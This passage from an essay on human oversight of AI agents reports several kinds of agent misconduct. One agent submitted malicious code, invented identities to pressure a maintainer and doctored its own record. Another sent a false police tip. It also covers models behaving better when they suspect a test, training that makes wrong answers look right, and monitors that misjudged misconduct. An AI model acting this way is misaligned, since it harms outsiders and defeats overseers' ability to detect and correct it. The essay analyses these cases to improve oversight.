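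Developers did most of their checking afterwards, and how thoroughly they checked depended on the job. One developer working on a large existing system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others let the agent work freely on prototypes. Reviewing code they had not written was slow, and one developer struggled even to change a font size. Developers also had to review the code again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

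They therefore took shortcuts. They skimmed summaries, treated the agreed plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. When they knew too little to judge, they tended to trust the agent, and one had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if the agents agreed. The car buyers in the GPT-5.1 experiment were similarly reassured by agreement, although it was no sign of accuracy.

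The interviews record what developers said they did, and nobody counted the errors they missed. These developers had the right expertise, chose the tasks, wrote the instructions, set the tests and could stop the agent at any time, which is more control than most participatory projects give users. They still skipped much of the checking, because careful checking would have used up the time the agent saved.

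One developer proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and treat the code as a black box. This is a clear version of the argument that users don't need to understand the internals, and it could apply outside software. Ward staff could write test cases for a scan-booking agent without reading its code. But like HealthBench's criteria, the tests would miss faults that nobody had thought of. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents' code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

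### Misjudging a tool's effect

Users can also badly misjudge how much an AI tool helps them. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI had increased it by 19%.

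The slowdown finding itself is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

The misjudgement is still relevant to oversight. Time is easy to measure, and these developers knew their projects very well, yet they got even the direction of the effect wrong. They may still have judged the code correctly, since assessing a change is different from estimating how long it took. But an organisation that asks its staff whether an agent is helping should also measure the agent's effect.

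### Wrong work that looks right

Training can make an agent's mistakes harder to recognise. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human feedback to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. They approved more answers from the trained models, although the answers were no better. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had become better at picking or inventing supporting evidence, and at writing programs that passed simple tests but were hard to read.

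Those models are now old, and a reviewer with a whole afternoon would have done better. But training of this kind still rewards whatever the raters approve, so it can improve the work or only its appearance. Involving domain users as raters does not remove the problem. If a developer trains a model on nurses' approval, the model's bad answers may lose the signs nurses use to recognise them. The GPT-5.1 experiment showed that plausible mistakes still get through with much newer models.

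People can also approve a bad action when they have the information they need to reject it. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 Americans to write a message, such as a reply to their mother's question about work, and then showed them an agent's version. The researchers had chosen versions that all gave away sensitive information, such as an employer's confidential plans, but 48% of participants preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. If participants had sent the agent's version whenever they preferred it, harmful disclosures would have risen from 15.7% in their own drafts to 38.4%. If they had also sent it whenever they liked both, the rate would have been 55.0%.

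After the comparison, the researchers listed each leaked item with the person who would receive it, and the participants themselves decided what counted as harmful. Until then, many had been thinking about tone and wording. This suggests that a request for approval should name the consequence ("this message tells your manager that you are looking for another job") instead of just showing the draft. Users would be good at choosing which consequences to name.

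### A test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, AI agents acted against people who did not know a test was going on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the conditions differed from public use. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

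In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, then created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. On the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It attributed the behaviour partly to its own test, because nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, and errors in some prompts made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions.

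The maintainer had not helped develop Mythos 5 or design the test, and did not need to understand either. Maintainers routinely judge strangers' code, and the project's rules already required human approval. Like the call screeners in Allegheny County, the maintainer had both professional knowledge and the power to say no. But the maintainer could refuse the agent only on that one project, and it was free to try elsewhere. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

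### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Another agent's action was much smaller but went unnoticed for far longer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, among other behaviours, the submission of a sensitive form on a real website. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

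Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, or 8 October by its own account. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, and it considers the real-world impact of this and similar cases minimal.

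Nobody at Anthropic noticed for 72 days after the tip, although the record existed all along, and the police were called nine days later. The tip contained a clue: it mentioned a person "matching the description", but the page described no suspect. A detective on the case might well have spotted this, but the tip was labeled as spam, which saved investigators' time but also meant they didn't see it. Even a detective who read it would probably have assumed it came from a crank.

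| Who | What they could see | Whether they recognised it | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainer | The code and the pressure to accept it | Yes, as code to refuse | The change to the project |
| AISI staff | Full records of every run | After an alert, three days after it began | All the runs |
| Philadelphia police | One tip among their spam | Only once Anthropic told them | The use of the tip |
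| Anthropic staff | Full records of the run | After 72 days | The evaluation |

In both incidents, the people who could control the agent had the records but were not looking at them, and the people outside saw only what reached them.

Involving domain users could have closed the gap in Anthropic's instructions, because anyone who works on murder cases or with victims' families would have objected to an agent filling in a tip form as practice. But the agent was visiting pages at random, so Anthropic could not have known to consult a Philadelphia detective. A general rule against submitting anything to a real website without permission would have protected the police and everyone else Anthropic did not consult.

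### Models that notice a test

Hospitals get much of their confidence in a model from pilots and from silent periods like the one Duke ran for Sepsis Watch. Sepsis Watch calculated its scores the same way whether or not anyone was using them. But a language model may detect signs that it is being tested, mention them in its reasoning and behave differently.

Anthropic has met this problem with the model that sent the false tip. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company says it withheld the full results of one group of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often stated that it was being evaluated. Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test, according to Upstox, an Indian brokerage with a news service. Anthropic called the effect moderate and argued that better tests, interpretability tools and observing the model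 in pilots still let it learn about important problems.

Pilots do not fully escape the difficulty. Suppose that an agent takes a harmful shortcut in 2% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of a hospital's pilot tasks, the rate in the pilot will be

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

A pilot of 500 tasks would have about a 37% chance of showing no harmful shortcuts (0.998⁵⁰⁰). The hospital might then conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below 0.6%. But if the agent suspected a test in only 10% of its everyday tasks, the rate in use would be 1.8%, or nine in every 500. A longer pilot would only measure the 0.2% more precisely.

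How serious this is depends on whether the model can detect that it is being tested. If a hospital silently records a model's advice on live cases, the input can be identical to that of normal use, which leaves the model nothing to detect. Agents are harder to test this way because either their actions take effect or testers have to simulate the results, and an unrealistic simulation can reveal the test. Domain users can help by supplying realistic cases or by letting the agent do real work with very limited permissions. In principle, white-box tools could also reveal signs that the model is treating a case as a likely test, even when its output doesn't mention this, although such tools gave uneven results in audits of planted faults.

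AISI's follow-up to its July incident shows how hard it is to interpret such tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack on the maintainer in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet with enough of the edits, the model usually said when asked directly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

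Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded, because only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked simply whether the maintainer was real. This is still bad news for domain users, whose most natural check on an agent is to ask what it would do.

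The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved because of such awareness or because of better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

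A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, sometimes because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A working developer would know that such a file doesn't show that the maintainer is simulated, since human programmers use these assistants too. But someone would have to read the reasoning to catch the mistake, and the reasoning often contained no warning. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems.

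### Records, permissions and the right to stop

Some safeguards don't depend on predicting how an agent will behave. If software outside the model blocks it from submitting forms, the block holds whether or not the model suspects it is being tested. A written instruction is weaker, as shown by the three attacks that went ahead despite an explicit instruction. AISI now recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may try to go beyond what it is allowed to do, and that they limit in advance what it could do.

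Users can help decide what an agent may do without approval. If a hospital introduces an agent to manage appointments, ward staff will know that a cancelled scan may take weeks to replace, while a badly drafted letter takes a minute to fix. Engineers could then let the agent draft letters freely but make it wait for a person's approval before it cancels anything. The staff should keep the list of actions that need approval short, because people who have to approve everything will soon approve without reading.

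Records are useful even when nobody can watch in real time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 stored transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August these revealed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which turned up no other cases as serious. AISI has searched about 40,000 of its own old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

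Users could not realistically do this by hand. At one minute each, the 9.2 million transcripts alone would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. Software has to do most of the reading, but it can be fooled too. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed misconduct by Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Sending certain actions to a person, whatever reasons the agent gives, would therefore be safer. Domain users could list those actions, and contacting someone outside the organisation would be an obvious entry.

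Users also need the right to stop an agent without first proving a fault, much like the condition on Duke's Model Facts sheet. Once AISI had a reason to look, it needed only an hour to end its runs. A ward would need a way to keep working by hand, as London's ambulance controllers had when their system froze in November 1992.

These arrangements do less for people like the maintainer and the police, who were not users and whom nobody could have identified beforehand. Such people need a way to tell that an agent has contacted them and to reach whoever runs it. If the false tip had included its sender's name, someone checking the site's spam could have alerted Anthropic in July.
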